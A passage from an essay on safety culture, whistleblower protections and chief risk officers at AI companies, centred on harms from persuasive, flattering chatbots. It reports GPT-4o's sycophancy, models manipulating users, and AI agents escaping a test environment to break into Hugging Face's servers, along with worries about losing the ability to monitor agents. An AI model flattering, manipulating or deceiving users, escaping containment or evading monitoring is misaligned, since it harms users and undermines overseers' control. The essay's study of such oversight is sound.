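The studies of safety climate concern accidents at work, where the people surveyed are often the ones who get hurt. A machine operator who ignores safety may lose a hand, but when an engineer makes a chatbot more flattering, only users are at risk, and they have no part in the company's culture. Nuclear plants are a closer parallel because their staff also protect the public, but an accident there would endanger the staff too.

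Near misses are an even bigger problem. When two aircraft pass too close, the crews or controllers usually know and can report where and when it happened. A conversation that almost persuades someone to stop taking a medicine leaves no such event to report. The user may be satisfied, and nobody at the company may ever read the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that users are also poor at noticing when a model misleads them.

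Many harms from persuasion would be invisible even to someone who read every conversation. Suppose that 2% of people taking a certain drug stop without telling their doctor each year, and that a chatbot raises this to 2.1%. If 100 million of its users take the drug, that is 100,000 more people a year. Of every 21 users who stop, 20 would have stopped anyway, and no one can tell which one stopped because of the chatbot. The harm can be detected only by comparing people who used the chatbot with similar people who did not, or by comparing users of two versions.

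Hendrycks and colleagues list products whose dangers took years to discover, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco, and recommend releasing new technology slowly. A slow release helps only if the company looks for the right problems in the meantime, which OpenAI did not do when it tested its flattering model. Delayed harm also weakens the case for measuring safety culture. If a safety climate survey predicts injuries less well over longer periods, it will probably be a poor predictor of harm that takes five years to appear.

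Some persuasion harms come from sudden changes, though. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's remarks about South Africa within days. The methods of high reliability organisations suit such cases fairly well. A tester's feeling that a model is slightly off is the kind of weak signal that staff on an aircraft carrier would investigate.

For slower harms, a company would have to create its own near misses by testing. It could measure how often each new version of a model agrees with users who are wrong, and investigate every increase as a near miss. It would need to set the threshold for warnings carefully, because Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings that come too often. With millions of conversations a day, flagging every flattering sentence would produce so many warnings that people would soon stop reading them.

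Finding the harm may still not be enough. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls. Kroll and colleagues cite this case and mention that Meta's chief operating officer had named a conference room "Only Good News". The harm was diffuse and slow, as harm from persuasion would be. Staff found it through research, but the company then failed to act on it.

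### Surveying an AI company

A safety climate survey could be useful at an AI company if it asked staff whether they would report a model that seemed manipulative, whether they know whom to tell, and whether they would expect the company to delay its release. General questions about safety could miss persuasion altogether.

It would be difficult to show that answers to a safety climate survey predict anything, because there are too few leading developers for a meaningful correlation between companies. Researchers would have to compare teams within a company, or the same team at different times, to see whether a better climate came before models that misled users less. They would need an independent test of the company's models and permission to survey its staff.

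Kroll and colleagues describe a culture that technology companies have already built around site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Google staff who helped create the discipline drew on an informal study of colleagues who had worked in safety-critical industries to identify common themes, such as rehearsing for disasters and writing up every failure. The study was not a climate survey, and it concerned reliable operation rather than harm to users.

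Its main tool is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure. For example, a service that may be unavailable for 0.1% of a 30-day month has a budget of about 43 minutes. Once the service has used up its budget, the engineers can delay new features. Senior managers can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. This addresses Silbey's objection better than most proposals because the company decides in advance when a concern will take priority, so an engineer does not have to be brave or well connected to stop a launch.

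Under a similar budget for persuasion, a company might let a model agree with users' factual mistakes in at most 5% of test conversations, and delay any version that exceeded the limit. The company already has a reason to keep to its error budget for availability, because it loses money when the service is down. It may have less reason to keep to a persuasion budget, because a flattering chatbot may bring users back more often. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, the commitment to safety has to come from outside, for example through regulation. Without that, executives could raise the limit to 8% the first time it delayed an important release.

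## Personal responsibility and the freedom to raise concerns

If executives relaxed a limit on flattery to save a launch, an employee who disagreed would need to know who made the decision and be able to object without losing their job. Hendrycks and colleagues want every employee to take personal responsibility for safety. Interviews with technology workers suggest that many already feel responsible but lack the authority to change the product. The law protects some employees who speak up, mainly those who report lawbreaking or a possible catastrophe.

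### The problem of many hands

When hundreds of people work on a product, each may do a reasonable job and the product may still cause harm that nobody answers for. This is known as the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's analysis of ordinary software to machine learning. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program. Separate groups of engineers write parts of it, often on top of software from elsewhere. Even more people work on a language model, including those who collect the data, rate the answers and write the system prompt.

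Suppose a company tests every change to its chatbot for how often the model agrees with users who are wrong, and blocks any change that raises the rate by more than one percentage point. Five teams each make a change that raises it by 0.8 points. All five changes pass, and if their effects add up, the new version agrees with mistakes four points more often than the old one. Every team followed the rule, and whoever set the limit had a good reason, since smaller differences could be noise. The changes that made GPT-4o flatter its users had also looked fine individually. Somebody should have tested the combination, but blaming a particular person is fair only if that was their job.

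People also disagree about what their jobs cover. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) observes that engineers may feel responsible for a product's quality and safety but not for its wider social effects, while managers may think mainly of revenue and their duty to the owners. Both groups could easily see a chatbot's influence on what its users believe as outside their jobs.

### Named owners and shared responsibility

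One remedy is to name the person responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), which examines 16 sets of ethical guidelines, distinguishes between identifying the people in charge beforehand and sanctioning those who behaved badly afterwards. Naming the responsible person achieves the first and makes the second easier. The other remedy is to encourage everyone to feel responsible, because anyone might notice a problem, including a tester or someone who reads customers' complaints.

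Personal responsibility and the freedom to raise concerns can work against each other. When one person is responsible for a problem, others may stop looking for it. But if everyone shares the responsibility, each person may assume that someone else has already reported it.

OpenAI faced this choice in 2026 when it split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to teams closer to the models. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this would bring research, safety and model development closer together. The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, accepted that there was a case for the change, because warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But a team that builds a product also has a reason to think it is safe.

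A company can combine personal responsibility with the freedom to raise concerns by giving people different duties. Everyone would have to report what worries them, and one named person would have to answer each report in writing and decide what to do. A tester who raised a false alarm would have done their job, and the named person would have to explain any decision to release the model despite a reported concern.

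### People hired to raise concerns

Some companies employ people specifically to make their AI more responsible. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done such work, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and other events. They approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

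Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but this achieved little. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. The ethics workers could rarely order changes, so they had to persuade people. One almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Persuasion depended on personal relationships, which were disrupted by frequent reorganisations that, for example, gave an intern three bosses in three months.

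The same intern's experience is especially relevant to persuasion. He worked for a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged, and he studied whether it should slow its product down to make it more responsible. To convince the company, he needed solid evidence that it would lose more money by doing nothing, but he never saw any. Someone worried about a flattering chatbot would probably need the same kind of evidence, and the harm would be much harder to measure than the rise in return visits.

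Another interviewee, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to be the one to find a problem just before a launch and have to tell the team to stop, with no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individuals to bear risks that a formal process should handle, and that people from marginalised groups bear more of them. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who led the work on datasheets. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Google fired her while she was trying to publish a paper about the harms of ever larger language models, though Google called it a resignation.

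These accounts come from people who were willing to talk, and their managers might describe the same events differently. Still, the one director the researchers interviewed for contrast did little to reassure them. He had never consulted his company's fairness team, and he said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times.

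A few interviewees described a better process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Most who had seen this process liked it, partly because getting concerns heard no longer depended on one person's courage or charm.

### Engineers with concerns of their own

Most people who build software have no official role in ethics. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 of them. They asked participants about any ethical concern they had ever had about a system, and let them decide what counted as ethical. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). A few concerns were about manipulation. One person had worked on a shop's website that falsely showed customers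 that an item was almost sold out.

The result of raising a concern depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible bug in software for construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. When a client wanted to round off the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance, the same engineer suggested that the software flag borderline cases for a closer look. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An employee of a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because the only remedy would have been to close the company.

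People with savings found it easier to object, while those with children, debts or work visas found it harder. Some people also found it harder to object when their boss was friendly.

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. They asked what the developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms in their work, for example by building a feature that could be used for surveillance. Only 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue, while 74% said they would build it. Among developers at social media companies, whose products are perhaps closest to persuasive chatbots, more than half said they would do so without significant objection. The question was hypothetical, and developers may well be less willing to object at work than in a survey. In the same survey, 81% said that the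 personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal.

### Responsibility without authority

The studies support a serious objection to relying on personal responsibility. If a company tells all its staff that they are responsible for safety but lets only product executives delay a launch, it can blame the staff for harm they had no power to prevent. Miklian and Hoelscher warn that blaming workers for carrying out their leaders' policies can help those leaders evade responsibility.

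A senior title does not necessarily solve this. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer reported in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups.

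But Widder and colleagues also heard from people whose objections had worked. A man who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A researcher who was worried about software that identifies faces pointed out that his team was too small for the original plan, and so steered the project towards the less troubling task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. One contractor resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project.

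We can't tell from these cases how often objections succeed, because the participants volunteered and described their own actions. Others quit and were replaced. When objections succeeded, either the company needed the person or the change they wanted was also cheaper or safer for the business. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), another interview study, likewise found that many people can put pressure on companies, but that results aren't guaranteed.

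This is discouraging for efforts to limit persuasion, because managers may see a request to reduce flattery as a request to make the product worse. So personal responsibility seems much more useful for finding problems than for getting them fixed when the fix costs money. It would be unfair to hold a tester responsible for more than an honest report.

### Silence agreements and whistleblower laws

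Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise it, according to Transformer. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Soon afterwards, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers.

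California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, has applied since January 2026. It protects two groups of employees, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Any employee may report a suspected violation of the law, as they already could under California's general whistleblower statute. "Covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger that breaks no law if it results from a "catastrophic risk". They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. In either case, employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right.

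Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the board every quarter. An employee can sue for damages if the company retaliates. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer.

SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting violations under the general statute, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The ban would not stop a company from asking its staff never to criticise it in the press.

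The most obvious gap is the lack of protection for contractors. Early drafts protected them, but the final amendments limited the protection to employees, as San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors to test their models. Contractors may therefore be among the first to see a model manipulate someone.

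The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reports in November 2025. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and, as LawAI notes, family members. It also protects some people who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on their report. An employee in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but might struggle to get a European court to protect their job.

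People who have a right to report concerns can still be harmed for doing so. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which draws on cases from several industries, found that whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43% to 57% of cases. Whistleblowers received death threats in four of the 30 cases. Only 13% reported anonymously, and people tended to turn to more independent outsiders as their case went on. These figures probably overstate the danger of whistleblowing and understate how often it is anonymous, because successful anonymous reports that a company deals with quietly are unlikely to become case studies.

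### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

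OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, carried by Scripps News. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a longer statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, it alleged a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and said it tolerates good-faith mistakes and encourages critical debate about safety. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

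Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

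They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. A research executive had told staff in a 7 October memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. Colleagues who don't know which account is right may become wary of raising concerns themselves. OpenAI could reduce that fear by having an independent person examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

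SB 53 might not have helped the three much. It protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it would not cover reports to METR. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, but only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

### Whether the law protects a warning about persuasion

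SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A model that swindled people on its own initiative might conceivably meet the definition, because the crimes include theft by false pretences. A model that persuaded thousands of people to stop taking their medicine would almost certainly not meet it. Even if many people died, each conversation would probably count as a separate incident.

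An employee would have a better chance of protection by reporting a violation of some other law. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If consumer protection law forbids such behaviour, any employee in California who reports it to the authorities is protected, whether or not they work on safety. The lawsuits also make it easier to argue that the employee had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law, even if OpenAI wins.

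The EU's protection covers more, because the AI Act prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An employee could report a chatbot that pressures lonely users into spending their savings. A model that has become slightly more flattering would be a much weaker case, since the change may be unintentional and the harm to any one user may be small.

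Staff with worries of that kind depend mostly on the company's own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its speak-up culture. The framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the policy or how the company applies it, but does not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. Some testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off before it came out. A report of that feeling would not concern a crime or a catastrophe, and might not concern a breach of the framework. A company that wants to hear such doubts would have to protect any honest report about how a model behaves, even one that turns out to be wrong.

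## What a chief risk officer does, and who holds such a post in AI companies

A tester's doubts about a model have little effect unless they reach someone who can delay its release. In a bank, that person might be the chief risk officer (CRO). A CRO's power depends on factors such as who can dismiss them and whether they can go to the board without the chief executive's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both have similar posts, but they deal mainly with the most severe risks.

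### A job from finance

Histories of the job usually begin with James Lam, who took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, General Electric's finance business. Financial firms had tended to manage each risk separately. One department managed the risk that borrowers might not repay and another the risk of falling markets, and often nobody below the chief executive considered what would happen if both went wrong at once. In 1995 Barings, a British bank, collapsed because of losses hidden by Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore. He could hide them because he also ran the office that processed his trades. The case became a standard argument for having someone outside the trading desk check what traders do.

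A CRO keeps a list of what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each item is, and proposes limits for the board to approve. When a risk exceeds its limit, the company can give up the activity, make it safer, insure against the loss or knowingly accept the risk. Insurance is little help with the worst AI risks. Anthropic warned investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A CRO at an AI company would therefore spend much of their time arguing for safeguards or delay.

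To manage the risks of persuasion, the chief risk officer might propose a limit on how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, and tell the board whenever a new version exceeds it.

### The three lines model

Companies often divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, last revised in 2020. The people whose work creates a risk are responsible for controlling it. A separate risk function, usually led by the CRO, sets standards and challenges their judgement. Internal audit checks whether both groups are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

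Under this model, the engineers who added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's reward signals would have been responsible for the risk that the data would make the model flatter people. The risk team would have asked why no test covered flattery and insisted on one. Some months later, internal audit would have picked a few releases and checked whether anyone had run the test and what the company had done about bad results.

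Separating the risk function from the owners has weaknesses. The owners understand the system best, so the risk function often depends on them for evidence. The owners may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. A reorganisation can also end the separation, as when OpenAI split up its Preparedness team in 2026 and the owners took over some of the risk function's work.

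The EU Code of Practice follows a similar pattern in its chapter on the most capable models. A company can meet the measure on responsibilities by having a board committee oversee the largest risks, making executives such as the head of research responsible for them, and assigning another executive, such as a CRO, to monitor them. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development.

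### What decides a CRO's power

A CRO who reports only to the chief executive can lose an argument without the board ever hearing about it. If the CRO reports only to the board, colleagues may see them as an outsider and tell them about a launch too late. US rules for large banks require the CRO to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This works best if the CRO can meet the committee without the chief executive.

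The company also has to decide whether the CRO can block a release or only advise against it. A chief executive can ignore advice, though it is then clear who made the decision. A veto is stronger, but other executives may then leave thinking about risk to the CRO. A CRO who vetoes too often will also make enemies, and may start saving the veto for emergencies. One compromise is to let only the board overrule the CRO, and only in writing.

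The scope of a CRO's veto matters as much as its strength. A CRO who could block only new models could not have blocked xAI's edits to Grok's system prompt, and might not have been able to block the update that led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

Without a budget, the CRO has to rely on tests run by the teams that want to launch, and good tests of persuasion are expensive. Suppose a CRO wants to know whether a new model moves people's opinions one point further than the old one on a 100-point scale. If opinions after the conversation have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment needs about 9,800 participants per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asking participants their opinions beforehand reduces that number, but each comparison would still need thousands of paid participants.

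Protection from dismissal supports all the other powers, since a veto is worth little if the chief executive can fire the person who uses it. Under EU banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management.

Pay can also weaken a CRO, though less visibly. The American bank rules require the CRO's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, which a bonus for revenue growth would not be. AI companies pay senior staff partly in shares, so almost all of them gain from growth. A company could hold back some of the CRO's pay for several years and cancel it if serious problems emerged, but harm from persuasion might take longer to appear or never be traced to the product.

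### The fictional CRO who gave in

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a fictional company that hires a chief risk officer (CRO) only because regulation requires one. When the executives discuss whether to train a new model, the CRO points out that the previous one has worrying hacking abilities and that the safeguards are not robust enough for a more capable one. The other executives are not concerned. One says that competitors do much less, and another says that the safeguards will have improved by the time the model is released. Outnumbered, the CRO reluctantly signs off.

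A few months after the release, news breaks that a hacker has used the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone before. The company blocks that kind of help but changes nothing fundamental. When it plans an even larger model, the CRO asks for a delay. The chief executive replies that the CRO said the same last time and it turned out fine. The CRO resigns but does not speak out, because all employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A more agreeable successor quickly approves the plans, and terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

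The executives never hold a formal vote and seem to want the CRO's signature, but the CRO gives in to pressure from colleagues. A formal veto might therefore have changed nothing. A limit agreed in advance, like an error budget, would probably have helped more, because the executives would have had to argue about a test result rather than simply treat the CRO as a pessimist.

The board does not appear in the story, so the CRO has nowhere to take the disagreement. Protection from dismissal would not have been enough, since nobody fires the CRO. The board would have needed to interview the departing CRO and choose the next one itself. Because it does neither, the company can replace a critic with someone who agrees, and outsiders never learn of the dispute.

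This is fiction, written to illustrate a danger, and is not evidence of how often real CROs give in. But a CRO would find it even harder to resist colleagues when the risk is persuasion. The fictional CRO could point to a hacker's arrest. A CRO worried about flattery might have only a small change in a test score as evidence, while many users were satisfied with the model.

### What experts thought in 2023

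*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. It covered 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks). Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, but only 38 answered the optional question about whether such companies should have a chief risk officer. Thirty of the 38 (79%) agreed, including 19 who strongly agreed. One disagreed, three were neutral and four did not know.

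Support was slightly below the 85% average for all 50 practices, mostly because of the people who were neutral or unsure. The respondents seem to have known more about testing models than about running companies. A quarter of them answered "I don't know" when asked whether companies should adopt enterprise risk management, the company-wide system that a CRO typically runs. That was the highest share of "I don't know" answers for any question.

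The survey did not cover whether the CRO should have a veto or whom the CRO should report to, but it included two related questions. Of 38 respondents, 32 agreed that at least two people should make critical decisions about models. And 41 of 51 agreed that companies should treat significant updates much like new models and repeat the risk assessment. Seven disagreed, among the highest levels of disagreement in the survey. Two years later, an update of this kind made GPT-4o flatter its users.

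These opinions came from people the researchers had chosen for their expertise, at a time when few companies had tried such arrangements. They are evidence that experts took the idea seriously in 2023, but not evidence that it works.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In its first policy on catastrophic risks, in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The post still exists in the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, makes sure it has enough resources, handles reports of violations and reviews major contracts.

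Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the directors. The procedure has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. If both have to approve, the RSO has a veto; otherwise the chief executive would presumably prevail.

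The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. An executive in Hendrycks and colleagues' story makes a similar argument, saying that competitors do much less. Under Anthropic's policy, a decision that depended on that argument would have gone to the board.

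Two other rules would have helped the fictional CRO. Staff can take complaints about the RSO to a member of the board, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the policy's governance section includes no reporting line for the RSO, no protection from dismissal and no rule on pay.

According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. If Kaplan still holds the post, he would be much harder to push aside than a hired executive, because he is one of the seven co-founders whose joint company holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But a chief science officer also helps to direct the research that creates the risks, so in the three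 lines model he would be challenging his own work. As a co-founder, he also has a lot to gain from the company's growth. Anthropic has signed the EU Code of Practice, and to meet its measure on responsibilities in the way described above, the company would need a different executive to monitor risk.

In October 2026 the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees who can elect and remove most of the directors have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report (Anthropic, 2026). An RSO who lost an argument with the chief executive would therefore have the committee and the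 trustees to turn to, but no stated right to do so.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which could make it harder to defend delaying a release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can actually refuse when profit conflicts with safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

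The company has shown that it will accept some delay. In late 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November, and that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The fictional CRO could not get this kind of delay. But Amodei supported the company's delay himself, so it does not show what would happen if the RSO wanted one and he did not.

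### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023, under Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company later moved him to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers on the team left soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The base pay was up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

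OpenAI's Head of Preparedness is responsible for ensuring that the company develops and deploys its systems safely and prepares for their risks, which Mint says include cybersecurity and mental health. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the appointment and said he would work very closely with Scandinaro on changes across the company. This access is valuable, but unlike a right to go to the board, it depends on Altman's goodwill. The advertised pay package also included shares in the company, so the Head of Preparedness benefits financially when OpenAI grows.

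The Head of Preparedness does not seem to have had a veto, at least under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, in which a group of senior safety staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The break-up of the Preparedness team has also made it less clear how many people the holder of the post leads. Turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders has continued, and in July 2026 the company said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

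### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto a model's release, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk limits.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A day after joining, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). A committee member who does not answer to the chief executive can speak more freely than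 a CRO, but also sees less of the daily work and depends on staff to report problems.

OpenAI's history also suggests that a body with formal power may be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The reasons for the dispute remain contested, so this is not a clear case of a board trying to stop something dangerous. But a committee that blocked a popular or profitable product could face similar pressure.

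### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In the safety frameworks they published in 2025, the other leading developers mostly relied on groups or unnamed managers. Google DeepMind had several internal councils review its most serious risks. Meta left release decisions to a leadership team, and Microsoft left them to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or people they chose. xAI said it had designated "risk owners" for particular risks. Microsoft has also had a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, a title closer to CRO.

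A group can draw on more kinds of expertise than one officer and is harder to intimidate. But if its members are anonymous and its decisions are private, outsiders cannot tell who should explain a bad release. Any of the four companies may have appointed a risk officer or changed its rules since then.

### Which posts amount to a CRO

The table compares the posts at Anthropic and OpenAI with the definition of a CRO.

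| Post | A senior executive? | Risks covered | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Not required by the policy, but Kaplan is one | Catastrophic risks | Decides together with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | No, directors | Safety and risk | The full board must approve some risk reports |
| OpenAI's Head of Preparedness | Probably | Severe risks, including cybersecurity and mental health | Apparently only advice |
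| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No, directors of the nonprofit | Safety and security | Can halt a release |

None of these is strictly a CRO, because the two committees are not executives and the other two posts cover only part of the company's risks. The RSO, who has a say in both development and deployment decisions, comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. The Head of Preparedness deals with similar risks but apparently has less authority.

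Anthropic could make the RSO's role much more like that of a bank's CRO by changing its policy to bar the RSO from also leading research, send the RSO's disagreements with the chief executive to the board, and require board approval to dismiss the RSO. OpenAI already has a committee that can stop a release, so it would gain more from giving its Head of Preparedness the right to report to that committee in private.

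## Whether chief risk officers reduce risk: evidence from banks and listed companies

Nobody seems to have measured whether the risk posts at Anthropic or OpenAI reduce risk. The evidence on chief risk officers (CROs) comes from other companies, mostly American banks. Banks with senior, well-paid CROs have tended to be safer than others. But simply having a CRO was not a sign of safety in one study, which found that banks with CROs held more of the riskiest investments. When a law forced large banks to appoint CROs, their risk did not fall more than other banks' risk did.

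### The study behind the proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a single study on the effects of CROs. Li, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Chief Risk Officer Appointments on Firm Risk*, analysed 435 listed American companies from 2006 to 2016 and found that appointing a CRO reduced the companies' risk. Operations also became more efficient, although the researchers had thought the extra controls might create bureaucracy and slow the companies down. The gain was larger where the CRO had more power among the top managers, and in industries that faced a greater threat of lawsuits or were changing quickly.

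The extra gains were in efficiency, so the finding about power does not show that a more powerful chief risk officer reduces risk further. The efficiency gains still sound promising for the leading AI companies, which work in a fast-changing industry and face many lawsuits.

The companies also chose when to appoint a CRO. A company that has just survived a scandal might hire one, dismiss the managers responsible and drop its most dangerous product in the same year. If the next few years are calmer, it is hard to know how much the CRO contributed. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in a company's accounts, but the accounts don't show how alarmed the board was.

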